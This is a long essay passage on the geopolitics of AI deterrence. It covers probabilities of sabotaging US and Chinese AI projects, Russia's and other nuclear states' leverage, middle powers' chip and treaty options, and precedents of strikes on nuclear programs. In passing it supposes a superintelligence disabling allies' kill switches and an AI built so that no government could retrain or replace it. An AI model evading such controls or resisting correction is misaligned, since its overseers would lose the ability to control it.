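If each country were willing to try every step on the ladder, and the chances at each step were independent, China would have about a 33 percent chance of stopping an American project, and the United States about a 43 percent chance of stopping a Chinese one. Both are below the 46 percent needed for deterrence in the earlier example, where the developer valued finishing the project at 100, holding back at 40, and being sabotaged at minus 30.

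Both threats could still work if each country also offered enough restraint of its own. If Chinese restraint raised the value of holding back from 40 to 60 for the United States, the American threshold would fall to 31 percent, just within China's reach. If China cared less about AGI and valued finishing at only 80, its threshold would be 36 percent when the United States also held back, and the American threat would deter it. If the United States raced on alone and holding back was worth only 10 to China, the threshold would be 64 percent and the threat would fail. Washington's willingness to limit its own project affects these results much more than American superiority in bombers does.

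Almost all of China's total comes from cyberattack, which is the hardest part to estimate. If the chance that Chinese hackers could cause a serious delay were 20 percent instead of 40, China's total would fall to about 20 percent. Holding back would then have to be worth more than 74 to the United States for the threat to work. No public evidence can settle which figure is more accurate, and the Chinese officers who would carry out the attack may not know either.

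The first reader of Delaney's essay expects the two countries to sabotage each other at a low level for a few years while both keep making progress. Cheaper training could end this. If training efficiency tripled each year, as the reader assumes, a model that costs a billion dollars to train today would cost about $4 million in five years. Either country could then train one at a secret site that the other never found. Better security could have the same effect, particularly if AI systems took over most of the work and left few employees for spies to recruit. China might then give up on sabotage and put all its effort into its own project, while trying to steal enough to stay close behind.

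## What can Russia and other nuclear-armed states threaten?

The United States and China each have an AI project that the other could sabotage. Russia has thousands of nuclear warheads, capable hackers and cruise missiles that can reach much of North America, but almost no frontier AI for anyone to sabotage. Six other countries have nuclear weapons but no leading AI project, and most of them have far fewer non-nuclear ways than Russia to reach one.

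### Russia's place in AI

Russia has far less money and data center capacity for AI than the United States, according to figures in bne IntelliNews' *Russia adopts AI regulations, lags behind in the race* (2026). All Russian developers together have $1.5 billion to $2.5 billion to spend on AI hardware. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta expect capital spending of at least $635 billion in 2026, more than 250 times as much, though not all of it is for AI. Russia's data centers have a combined capacity of 1.2 to 1.7 gigawatts, and a single American campus near Memphis already runs at 1.3. Russian officials like to describe their country as a leader, and Sergey Boyarsky, who chairs a parliamentary committee on information policy, named China, the United States and Russia as the three countries in the AI race. The article quotes his remark, which these figures make hard to defend.

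Russia also struggles to get chips. Its imports of the main kinds used for AI were 84 percent lower in 2024 than before the invasion of Ukraine, according to a Wall Street Journal analysis in To Vima's *Putin Wanted AI Supremacy*. China and Hong Kong supplied 92 percent of the remaining imports, up from 22 percent in 2021. Russian companies had relied on gray-market imports, but these fell from thousands of servers in 2024 to dozens in 2026. In May 2026 Sberbank, the state-controlled bank that leads Russia's AI effort, said it was looking for Chinese chips, according to the Atlantic Council's *Russia wants to sell ‘sovereign AI’ abroad*. It may wait a long time, because Chinese chipmakers serve Chinese customers first.

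Most Russian models are adaptations of Chinese ones. The newspaper Novaya Gazeta Europe tested the main Russian models and found that all except Sberbank's GigaChat were built on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Russian customers also often use Chinese models directly. Meduza's *Demand for Chinese AI models surged in Russia* (2026) reports that Yandex's own models accounted for only 54 percent of usage on Yandex's AI platform in the first half of 2026, and Chinese models accounted for most of the rest.

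Kiselev (2026), in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*, blames Russia's lag in AI on weak property rights and courts as well as war, sanctions and emigration. If that is right, Russia could not catch up quickly even if the sanctions ended.

### Nothing to hit in return

If Russia sabotaged an American AI project, wrecking Sberbank's GigaChat in return would have little effect beyond embarrassing the company. The United States would have to threaten Russia's armed forces, oil income or electricity supply instead.

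The United States has already carried out many of the economic threats it could make against Russia. American sanctions are extensive, but some American technology still reaches Russia. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* examined 705 AI-related components and found that American firms had made 57 percent of the processors. It is also unclear whether Washington wants to go further, since The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin end historic summit* (2026) reports that President Trump has rejected new sanctions on Russia. Military retaliation would hurt Russia but risk nuclear war. A cyberattack on Russian banks or power stations may be the most usable reply, but Russia could respond with a cyberattack of its own.

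Russia's weakness in AI might make its threat more believable because, as Delaney notes, it cannot otherwise compete. A Russian leader cannot hope, as a Chinese leader can, to catch up or at least to follow closely enough that the United States never gains a decisive strategic advantage. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would also take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes.

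Russia could instead rely on China for protection, using Chinese models and leaving Beijing to deal with American AI, though this would be humbling. Russian companies already use Chinese models.

It is hard to tell how much foreign AI projects frighten Vladimir Putin. In 2017 he told students that whoever led in AI would rule the world. He returned to the subject at a Moscow AI conference on November 26, 2026, and Russian news outlets gave opposite accounts of the speech. RBC's *Путин пересмотрел свои слова* (2026) reported that Putin had revised the old remark and now thought that even the newest models do not guarantee superiority. Infox's *Страна-лидер в ИИ* (2026) reported that he had repeated it. A week earlier, according to Argumenty i Fakty's *Путин отметил глобальное преимущество РФ* (2026), he had claimed a global advantage for Russia in AI. If he believed that, he would have little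 reason to sabotage anybody, but he may have said it for effect.

### Can a nuclear arsenal replace missing reach?

Nuclear weapons need little accuracy, and a state with long-range missiles can use them against distant targets. They therefore give Russia a high r, the chance that it could disable an American project if it tried. The threat is weaker on w, the chance that Russia would try. Delaney ranks small nuclear strikes on data centers and high-altitude nuclear bursts as the least likely of the steps he lists for disrupting a rival's AI.

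But a nuclear threat may not need to be very believable. In the earlier example, with finishing worth 100 and holding back 40, the threshold for deterrence was 46 percent. If the developer's loss is a nuclear war and rises from 30 to 10,000, the threshold becomes

(100 − 40) / (100 + 10,000),

or about 0.6 percent. If r is 0.9 and the developer sees a 1 percent chance that Russia would really attack, then q is 0.9 percent and the threat works. If the developer puts that chance at one in a thousand, q is 0.09 percent and the threat fails. Everything depends on which of two tiny probabilities a president believes. It also depends on whether stopping the project would actually make nuclear war less likely, since a state that gets its way once may come back with another demand.

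The researcher who modeled strikes on compute mentions in passing that the leader of a nuclear-armed third state with no AI infrastructure might see no choice but to threaten the American and Chinese projects together, to gain time to negotiate from strength. Apart from Russia, six states could in theory consider such a threat. Pimpale, in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, observes that all six lack a strong AI industry of their own. The warhead figures below are Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates for January 2025.

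| State | Warheads | Which AI leader its nuclear missiles can reach | What makes such a threat unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | 290 | Both | It is an American ally |
| Britain | 225 | Both | It is an American ally and draws its missiles from a stock shared with the US Navy |
| India | 180 | China | It promises not to use nuclear weapons first |
| Pakistan | 170 | China, in part | It built its arsenal against India and buys most of its arms from China |
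| Israel | 90 | China, perhaps in part | It relies on American weapons and has never admitted to having an arsenal |
| North Korea | 50 | Both | It depends on China for nearly all its trade |

Only North Korea is both hostile to the United States and able to reach it, and it can threaten terrible punishment but has almost no ability to stop an American AI project. It has at most ten missiles that can cross the Pacific. Pimpale puts the accuracy of each of the 44 American interceptors at 55 percent. If four interceptors engage each missile and they fail independently, a missile gets through with probability 0.45⁴, or about 4 percent, and the chance that at least one of ten gets through is about 34 percent. No president would accept a one-in-three chance of losing Los Angeles in order to invade North Korea. But ten missiles aimed at ten data centers would on average destroy less than half of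 one data center.

### The record of nuclear threats

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (2013), by Todd Sechser and Matthew Fuhrmann, tests whether nuclear weapons help states get their way through threats. It uses Sechser's database of more than 200 cases between 1918 and 2001 in which one state demanded that another change what it was doing and threatened force if it refused. A threat counted as successful if the target met all the demands before the challenger had to use much force. Nuclear-armed states succeeded about 20 percent of the time, compared with about 32 percent for other states. The paper found no clear effect of nuclear weapons once it allowed for other differences, such as conventional strength.

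Nuclear threats may still be useful despite these figures. Nuclear states may make demands that are harder to meet, and the database leaves out targets that give way before anyone makes a threat.

Matthew Kroenig reached a more favorable result in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, published in the same issue of the same journal. He studied 20 crises between nuclear-armed states and paired each state with each of its opponents, which gave 52 observations. The side with more warheads got what it wanted a little over half the time, and the side with fewer about one time in six. The observations are far from independent, since each crisis contributes more than one. They also include crises in which the winner only had to keep what it already had, which is usually easier than forcing an opponent to change course.

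Even if Kroenig is right, most of the states in the table gain nothing, because the United States and China have more warheads than any of them. Russia has roughly as many as the United States, so it has no real superiority over it. Russia has several times as many as China, but China supplies Russia with chips and models. Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal, in *Winning with the Bomb* (2009), also found that nuclear weapons give a state an advantage in a crisis with an opponent that has none, but both AI leaders have them.

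Sechser and Fuhrmann give two reasons why nuclear threats usually fail. Nuclear weapons are poor tools for seizing what is in dispute, such as a province, and using them would do the attacker far more harm than most disputes justify. The first reason doesn't apply to an AI project, which the attacker wants to destroy rather than capture. The second is weaker than usual if a state thinks its survival is at stake. Nuclear threats may therefore succeed somewhat more often against AI projects than they have in past disputes, but the attacker would still be risking its own destruction to prevent a danger that might never arrive.

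### Why stopping a running project is harder

A nuclear state that told Washington or Beijing to shut down an existing AI project would be practicing compellence, not deterrence. The economist Thomas Schelling drew this distinction in *Arms and Influence* (1966). He explained that a state trying to deter can make its threat and wait, perhaps forever, because the other side has to move first. To compel, a state has to set a deadline, then act or back down if the other side hasn't complied by then.

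In November 1958 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev gave the Western powers six months to agree to withdraw their troops from Berlin. They stayed, and the Soviet Union did nothing when the deadline passed. A Russian leader who gave an American laboratory six months to stop training would face the same choice between carrying out the threat and backing down, and would also have to find out whether the laboratory had really stopped.

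Giving way would also be more humiliating for the target than never starting an intelligence recursion, since a government that never starts can say it didn't want to. If it switches off a project worth hundreds of billions of dollars after a nuclear threat, it has visibly surrendered and will expect another threat soon.

A nuclear state would therefore do better to forbid something that has not yet happened. For example, it could say it would treat an attempt to disable its nuclear forces as an act of war, whether or not AI had designed the weapons. That threat is much easier to believe, but it would not stop the AI project.

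### Survival without a veto

The war in Ukraine shows the difference. When Russia invaded in February 2022, Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences greater than any in their history. NATO governments did not send troops to fight, but they did send weapons, cautiously at first and later including tanks and long-range missiles. In November 2024, the United States let Ukraine fire American missiles at targets inside Russia. Russia's nuclear arsenal probably helped keep NATO out of the war, but it did not stop NATO from supplying Ukraine.

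North Korea's arsenal has worked in much the same way. The United States bombed Iran, which had no nuclear weapons, in 2025 and 2026, but it has not bombed nuclear-armed North Korea. Kim Jong Un also got summits with Trump in Singapore in 2018 and Hanoi in 2019, but he left Hanoi without the sanctions relief he had asked for.

An AI project in another country may alarm a nuclear state, but it isn't an attack, so it is more like the weapons sent to Ukraine than like an invasion. Russia's published nuclear doctrine, revised in November 2024, allows a nuclear response to a conventional attack that critically threatens the country's sovereignty. A US president who continued to train a model in Texas would probably rely on Russia's leaders agreeing that the training is not an attack.

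A nuclear arsenal can still win a country a place in negotiations. On November 19, 2026, Xi Jinping hosted Trump and Putin in Shenzhen, at the first meeting of all three countries' leaders. *Xi chairs groundbreaking China-Russia-U.S. summit with Putin, Trump* (Xiong, 2026) reports that they agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks and that Putin offered to strengthen international cooperation on governing AI. Trump spoke of the three countries' special responsibility as nuclear powers. Russia's AI industry would not have earned it an invitation. Jonathan Eyal of the think tank RUSI told The Straits Times that Putin had gained credibility and escaped pariah status.

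The researcher's third state may be right that nuclear weapons can get it a place in the talks. Russia got one without publicly threatening any data centers. But the summit produced no reported limit on anyone's AI, and analysts quoted by The Straits Times doubted that it would settle the larger disputes, including those about AI.

Russia would find it hard to threaten both the American and Chinese projects. If it threatened only the American project and the United States gave in, China, which borders Russia, would take the lead. To prevent that, Russia would have to threaten China too, and so risk losing its access to chips and models as well as its most important partner. North Korea has the same problem. Threatening both countries would also give them a common enemy, and they might find it easier to deal with that enemy than with each other.

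### Could AI make the arsenals useless?

A nuclear state can safely ignore a rival's AI project only if its own weapons will still protect it afterward. Some strategists expect superintelligence to end that protection, and Pimpale describes how AI well short of superintelligence could also end it.

The argument is mainly about cost. Satellites that track submarines and mobile launchers, more accurate missiles and large numbers of interceptors all use known technology, but they are too expensive today at the required scale. If AI did most of the design work, a superpower might be able to afford them, including perhaps 100,000 interceptors in space. Pimpale estimates that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need two to five years to reach that point. Only the United States and China could plausibly try, and the analysis treats Russia only as a target.

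Delaney doubts that it would work. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks, and an attempt to disable every missile at once would probably leave dozens of warheads ready to launch. Both could be right about different arsenals. Russia had about 1,700 deployed warheads in January 2025, so an attack that destroyed 98 percent of them would leave 34. The same success rate against North Korea's 50 warheads would leave one. Britain normally keeps a single missile submarine at sea, so a rival that learned to find it could disarm the country within hours.

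Small nuclear states should therefore worry earlier than Russia, although they can do less about it. NATO may give Britain and France some protection, because an attacker would have to disable several countries' weapons at once.

Pimpale's two to five years also affect when a threat would make sense. A trained model does not disarm anyone until somebody builds the satellites and interceptors. Russia could therefore let an American project run and make its threat only when the United States started deploying interceptors. The threat would be easier to believe then, because Russia's own survival would be at stake. If it waited, though, it might not notice the deployment. Pimpale suggests that an attacker could disguise weapons in orbit as something harmless, such as a data center.

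### Preventive war

Hendrycks and Khoja fear a preventive war, which would come after Russia lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' AI. Russia could lose both hopes without any dramatic event, because better security at American laboratories would make both sabotage and theft harder. Theft is worth less to Russia than to China because a stolen model needs chips to run on. With a few dozen new servers a year, Russia could run a stolen system, but not on anything like the American scale.

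The earlier conclusion about whether a Chinese attack would be rational largely holds for Russia too. A covert cyberattack might be worth the risk, but a missile attack on American soil almost certainly would not be, unless Russia's leaders thought American dominance far worse than a nuclear war.

States do not always reason this way. In 1941, after the United States cut off Japan's oil, Japan's leaders expected their reserves to run out within about two years. Several of them doubted they could win a long war against a country with many times their industry, but they attacked because they thought their position would only get worse. A government that saw superintelligence coming and had no other way to stop it could think the same.

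Cold War history gives some reason to doubt that Russia would attack a rival's AI project. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear program before its first test in 1964, and Soviet officials sounded out the United States about such an attack in 1969. Neither country went ahead, though each was far stronger than China. Russia, by contrast, would be the weaker side in AI and would be attacking a country that could destroy it within the hour.

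The United States could reduce the danger by giving Russia something to lose, such as access to advanced AI that the United States could withdraw after an act of sabotage, but Congress would be very hard to persuade. China may be better placed to make Russia feel less desperate, because Russian companies already build on Chinese models and China could sell them the chips to run more of them.

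## Do middle powers and small states gain any protection?

Most countries have neither an arsenal like Russia's nor hackers like China's, and they will have to accept whatever the leaders build. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) concludes that they can do very little about it alone. It models how states would behave if AI took over most AI research and no international agreement prevented dangerous development. In that scenario, the leader's advantage would keep growing, and a middle power that started behind could never catch up.

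The paper allows for two partial exceptions. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a superpower by withholding chips or the machines that make them, but only for the "handful of years" the superpower would need to build its own supply chain. Middle powers with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but nobody could say exactly what would trigger such a threat, and these countries would have no smaller steps to take before using the weapons.

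The remaining option for a middle power is to ally with one superpower, which the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager." For this to work, the patron has to reach superintelligence first, keep control of it, avoid a great war on the way, and then respect its ally's independence when nothing forces it to. If each of these had a 70 percent chance, given the ones before it, the chance of all four would be about 24 percent.

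Those are poor odds, but neutrality may be no better. A war between superpowers or an uncontrolled AI would hurt neutral countries too, so neither risk is much of a reason to avoid having an ally. The argument also depends heavily on AI automating AI research. The paper offers no detailed forecast for what happens if progress stalls before then, though it warns that foreign companies could still automate much of a middle power's economy and leave the country with little diplomatic weight.

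### Sheltering behind someone else's threat

A country may benefit from MAIM without threatening anybody. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a state can expect its AI project to be sabotaged if any rival thinks the project poses an unacceptable risk. If fear of Chinese sabotage stops the United States from racing to superintelligence, Brazil and Kenya are safer too, without having to do anything themselves.

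Middle powers and small states are safer only if China's threat is strong enough, which is doubtful. The earlier rough guesses put China's chance of stopping an American project at about 33 percent, below the 46 percent needed in the running example. China would also be acting for its own reasons, so Washington might be able to persuade it not to attack by offering it a share of the technology and a say in how to use it. If Beijing accepted, its willingness to attack would fall to almost nothing and the project would go ahead, leaving Brazil to face two superpowers that had reached a deal without consulting it.

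Smaller states also lose this protection if the United States and China advance at the same pace, each satisfied that the other has no lead. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend joint off-switches, which would let rivals shut down one another's projects, and they expect the standoff to end eventually, with states building more capable AI under inspection. If only the United States and China control the off-switches, other states have to hope that one of them will object in time. Both have good reason to fear losing control of a superintelligence, but if they are in a hurry, they might accept a risk that Kenya would refuse.

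China has even less reason to prevent harms that fall only on third countries. An American AI that put half of Brazil's office workers out of a job would be a disaster for Brazil, but it wouldn't give the United States a decisive strategic advantage over China. If China carried out its threat, bystanders could also suffer, as Emirati banks did when Iran hit Amazon's data centers.

### Threatening together

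Three states that each have a 20 percent chance of stopping a project are all far below the threshold of 46 percent. If their chances are independent, though, the chance that at least one of them succeeds is

1 − 0.8³ = 0.488,

or about 49 percent, which is just enough to deter. Weaker states need many more partners:

| Each state's chance of stopping the project | States needed to deter |
|---|---|
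| 20% | 3 |
| 10% | 6 |
| 5% | 13 |
| 1% | 62 |

The three states' chances of success are unlikely to be fully independent. If all three rely on the same software flaw, the developer can stop them all by fixing it, and their combined chance is still only 20 percent. Even partial dependence can make the threat fail. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that the developer has already fixed the flaw, and each state has a 40 percent chance of success if it hasn't. Each state's overall chance is still 20 percent, but their combined chance is 0.5 × (1 − 0.6³), or about 39 percent. All three states could also back down together, for instance if the United States threatened to cut off trade with anyone who attacked.

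A coalition of three is also easy to break, because the developer has to win over only one government to bring the combined chance down to 36 percent. A coalition of four could lose one member and still deter, but the group would have to persuade a fourth government to join.

States have mostly failed when they sought partners to attack a nuclear program. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that Israel approached Iran in 1977 about Iraq's reactors, the Soviet Union approached the United States about South Africa's program, and Libya asked Iraq and the Soviet Union to help strike Israel's reactor at Dimona. None of these requests led to a joint attack. India wanted to destroy Pakistan's enrichment plant together with Israel, and Indira Gandhi approved a strike, but India called it off at the last minute.

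Middle powers might make more difference by adding to a superpower's threat. By the earlier guesses, the United States has about a 43 percent chance of stopping a Chinese project. An ally with an independent chance of only 6 percent would raise the combined chance above the threshold. Japan or South Korea might be able to provide that, since their missiles can reach some Chinese data centers. Against an American project, China would need a partner with a chance of about 20 percent, and it is hard to think of one other than Russia. Joining the American threat would protect Japan from a Chinese superintelligence but not from an American one.

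Two recent plans try to organize weaker states. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, from the group that wrote the model, proposes that members of an agreement first stop selling AI hardware and software to countries outside it and stop buying AI services from them. If those countries crossed agreed red lines, all the members would respond together so that none faced retaliation alone. They would impose sanctions, then embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defense.

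The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20 percent of both world GDP and world population. The European Union, Britain and Japan together produce about a quarter of the world's output but have about 8 percent of its people, so they would need India or several other populous countries to join.

Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, attributes the plan to two AI safety organizations, Conjecture and ControlAI, and praises them for being honest about what stopping a superpower would take. But Leicht thinks the plan is impossible to sell because members could not back out gracefully and would be rewarded for defecting. This assessment seems right, at least until governments are much more frightened than they are now. According to the plan, even complete isolation might not stop a superpower that believed total victory was close. Members would then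 have to consider force, and most of them have very little ability to strike targets as far away as Texas or Inner Mongolia.

A 2026 proposal for "multi-sovereign" deterrence builds on MAIM and would give weaker states some power to sabotage AI projects. Governments would move most frontier compute to a few remote facilities run by an international organization. A minority of the member states, perhaps 30 percent, could shut down the chips from a distance. States with missiles could still bomb the facilities if someone seized control of the organization.

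Under the proposal, Britain, France and the EU would lead by forming a coalition, making their nuclear forces harder to destroy, and announcing in advance, in deliberately vague terms, what kinds of AI development they would not tolerate. If others went ahead anyway, the coalition would escalate from market restrictions to cyberattacks and then to missile strikes.

If the proposal worked, Kenya would have a vote on whether a dangerous project continued. But the United States and China would first have to give up control of most of their chips, and the states pressing them to do so have few ways to hurt them short of nuclear war. The proposal argues that the United States would have little reason to answer a French missile strike with nuclear weapons, since France could destroy roughly half of the American economy in return. That may be true, but the United States could do far more damage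 to France, so the French threat to strike is hard to believe. The author also doubts that France would act before AI was doing much of AI research, and is unsure whether the approach would do more good than harm.

### Leverage without an attack

Refusing to sell something is much easier than bombing a data center. It is usually legal, a government can reverse it the next day, and it requires no cyber or military reach.

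| State | What it controls | How soon a refusal would hurt | Why refusing is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Most production of leading AI chips | Within months | It relies on American support against China |
| South Korea | Most of the specialized memory that AI chips need | Within months | It relies on American troops against North Korea |
| Netherlands | The only machines that can print the most advanced chips | Over years, since existing machines would keep running for a while | The machines contain American parts, and it is a NATO ally |
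| United Arab Emirates | Land, power and money for data centers | Slowly, since most of its planned capacity is unbuilt | It depends on American chips |

A refusal to sell chips, like an attack on the factories, has to come before the important chips have shipped. TSMC's factories in Arizona also weaken Taiwan's position a little every year.

The Netherlands has already shown that this kind of leverage works. Chatham House, a London think tank, calls the dominance of the Dutch company ASML a geopolitical bargaining chip. Since 2019 the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling its most advanced chipmaking machines to China, which is a large part of why China still makes so few good AI chips. But the Dutch did this under American pressure, so the United States was using Dutch leverage against China.

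Other states in the supply chain have also sided with Washington. Pax Silica, an American-led arrangement for cooperation on chips, minerals and energy, has 24 signatories, including Japan and South Korea, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). The EU joined in June 2026, though France at first opposed it. Brookings expects middle powers to keep siding with Washington as long as they have no framework of their own. Leicht thinks that using their position to halt AI development would be economically suicidal for them, though some might try it after a few very bad years.

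Middle powers might do better to ask for less. An essay from Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that they keep supplying the United States with chips and diplomatic support in return for access to its best AI on the same terms as American companies. To have leverage, they would have to be willing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to China instead, which the essay acknowledges is far outside what is politically acceptable today.

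A modest demand needs a much weaker threat behind it. Suppose the United States values finishing its project alone at 100, as before, but values finishing it and sharing access at 90. If it would lose 30 when the threat succeeded, the threshold is

(100 − 90) / (100 + 30),

or about 8 percent. States that could never force the United States to stop might well have an 8 percent chance of disrupting its plans badly, and Washington would then do better to share.

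The UAE has bargained with some success. Chatham House says the country used its money, energy and location to obtain advanced chips and models from the United States, but warns that a junior partner has few options if the superpower's priorities change. In June 2026, for example, Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's newest models. A state can also lose leverage when a foreign company buys one of its leading laboratories. Chatham House considers Google's 2014 purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind a major strategic loss for Britain.

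### Making the leader vulnerable by treaty

Under a deal to exchange chips for access, the United States could stop sharing once it had superintelligence, because it might no longer need anyone's chips. Forethought's answer, which it credits to the AI Futures Project, is to give allies "kill switches" that would let them destroy American data centers if the United States broke its promise. Another version would put the data centers somewhere easy to attack, such as space.

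The treaty would give weak states a reach they could never build themselves. If a switch worked 90 percent of the time, the threat would pass the 8 percent threshold even if the United States saw only about a 9 percent chance that its allies would use the switch.

The United States might agree to a switch because it needs its allies while the race with China is still close. Those allies have good reason to doubt a promise that the United States could break without consequence. A switch would make the promise believable, so they would have less reason to hedge by courting China.

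There are also strong reasons to refuse. Someone could steal a switch or use it by mistake, and China could put pressure on whichever ally seemed weakest. Requiring several allies to act together would make misuse less likely but also make the threat easier to ignore. A president would have to persuade Congress to let foreign governments destroy American property worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

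The arrangement would also weaken quickly unless the United States kept adding switches to new data centers. At the recent rate of growth, if it fitted them to all its data centers today but to none that it built later, half of its compute would be out of its allies' reach in seven months and nine-tenths in under two years. Inspectors would therefore have to check every new site. Even then, the United States could leave the treaty, as it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, or a superintelligence might find a way to disable the switches.

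Forethought's more ambitious idea is to build a superintelligence that refuses to help its owner crush other countries. On an optimistic view, the United States would give up little, because it could still become as rich as it liked. But the promise would bind only if no future American government could retrain the AI, replace it, or bomb the computers it ran on. The essay acknowledges that this might seem insane to Americans, and compares verifying such a promise to predicting who would win a civil war. The switches are more plausible because inspectors can at least examine them.

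### What happens to a weak state's own project?

A middle power that trusted none of these arrangements might try to build superintelligence itself. It would then face threats of sabotage that it could not make in return. MIRI's Technical Governance Team argues that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter projects in countries that stayed outside an agreement. *Article XII* of a draft treaty on the website If Anyone Builds It goes further. It would treat superintelligence developed "anywhere on earth" as a threat to every party and allow the parties to take "Protective Actions" to prevent it, possibly before any attack on them. The rule would apply to strong and weak states, but it would be far easier to enforce against Brazil than against the United States.

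Attacks on nuclear programs are the closest precedent. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2010), in *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace*, collected the known cases from 1941 to 2000 in which a state attacked, or seriously considered attacking, another's nuclear facilities, and tested statistically what made this more likely. Their main analysis covered targets that did not yet have nuclear weapons. States were more likely to attack, or consider it, if they had already fought the target, if the target was highly autocratic, and if its foreign policy clashed with theirs. Fear of military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fox and colleagues later reproduced the result about past conflict using the original data and code, which confirms the calculation but doesn't test the theory on new cases.

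The table adds later attacks to the main ones that Fuhrmann lists.

| Date | Attacker | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1942–44 | Britain and its allies | Heavy water plant in German-occupied Norway | A failed raid, then bombing that cost a few months' production |
| 1980 | Iran | Osiraq reactor in Iraq | Minor damage |
| 1981 | Israel | Osiraq reactor in Iraq | Reactor destroyed |
| From 1984 | Iraq | Bushehr power plant in Iran | Varying damage over several raids |
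| 1991 | United States | Many sites in Iraq | Heavy damage, but some sites escaped because nobody knew of them |
| 1991 | Iraq | Dimona reactor in Israel | Missiles missed |
| 1993 | United States | Enrichment plant in Iraq | One method of enrichment set back |
| 2007 | Israel | Reactor in Syria | Heavy damage, after which Syria razed the site |
| 2025 | Israel and the United States | Enrichment and other sites in Iran | Severe damage, with the length of the delay disputed |
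| 2026 | Israel and the United States | Iran, in a wider war | Uranium stocks left without inspection |

Middle powers often appear in the table as attackers, but mainly against neighbors and regional enemies. Only one attack, Iraq's in 1991, was on a state that already had nuclear weapons, and it failed. The attacked states without nuclear weapons were all undemocratic. Fuhrmann considers it unthinkable that the United States would have bombed Britain's nuclear program in the early 1950s. By the same logic, a Dutch or Japanese AI project would be fairly safe from American missiles, but an Iranian one would not.

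Very weak states don't appear as attackers. Fuhrmann gives the example of Zambia, which might have feared a South African bomb in the 1970s but could hardly have destroyed the facilities by itself. The evidence for this comes more from the case histories than from the statistics. Fuhrmann notes that many of the factors affecting an attack's downsides or chance of success were not significant in the statistical study, perhaps because it also counted governments that considered attacking but didn't.

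Iran has been the hardest test of the theory. Fuhrmann and Kreps (2012), in *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities*, thought an attack less likely than the press implied. Only two strikes on nuclear facilities since 1941 had come in peacetime, both by Israel against countries it had fought before, and Israel had never fought a direct war with Iran. Iran's program also had too many sites to destroy easily. Israel attacked in June 2025 despite this forecast, but the theory held up somewhat better because the two countries had already exchanged missile strikes twice in 2024.

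*What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability* (2026) finds that Iran became less secure between 2023 and 2025 as it moved closer to a nuclear bomb. Its leaders had worried that showing off the program might invite an attack, so they worked on it quietly while trying to calm relations abroad, but Israel and the United States attacked anyway. A half-built superintelligence might be even worse to have, because it would alarm other countries without providing any defense.

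Retaliation didn't protect Iran either. BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) contrasts Iraq and Syria, which did not hit back, with Iran, which retaliated massively in 2025, though largely without result. The attackers struck again eight months later. The bombing continued even though Iranian forces, War on the Rocks reports, responded within hours on several fronts, apparently without waiting for central orders. BESA Center also calls American participation in the 2025 attack vital, so even Israel, the most practiced attacker on the list, needed a superpower's help against a large and dispersed program.

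A small state's AI project would probably be more like Iraq's nuclear program in 1981, with nearly everything at one or two sites. If the United States had a 95 percent chance of disabling the project, the threat would deter the state as long as it thought an attack was about as likely as not. The United States might never need to attack, because it could refuse to sell the state the chips.

### Which states are best placed?

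Armed middle powers such as Britain, France and India can deter an invasion but not a superpower's AI project. Their forces would matter most when the superpowers' own threats were close to the threshold for deterrence, and a state leading in AI that wanted their support might offer access to its models in return. An isolated armed state like Iran gains much less. It can damage data centers in neighboring countries, but an AI project of its own would be bombed.

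Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands have the strongest bargaining position if they ask for access and use their leverage early. Working together would make it harder for the superpowers to play them off against each other.

Small states have no comparable asset. A rival's threat can protect them while it lasts, but they can't prolong it. Their best opportunity is probably in treaties that count people or member states. A coalition that must include a fifth of the world's population needs poor and populous countries, and if 30 percent of members could switch off a project, a small state's vote would count as much as France's.
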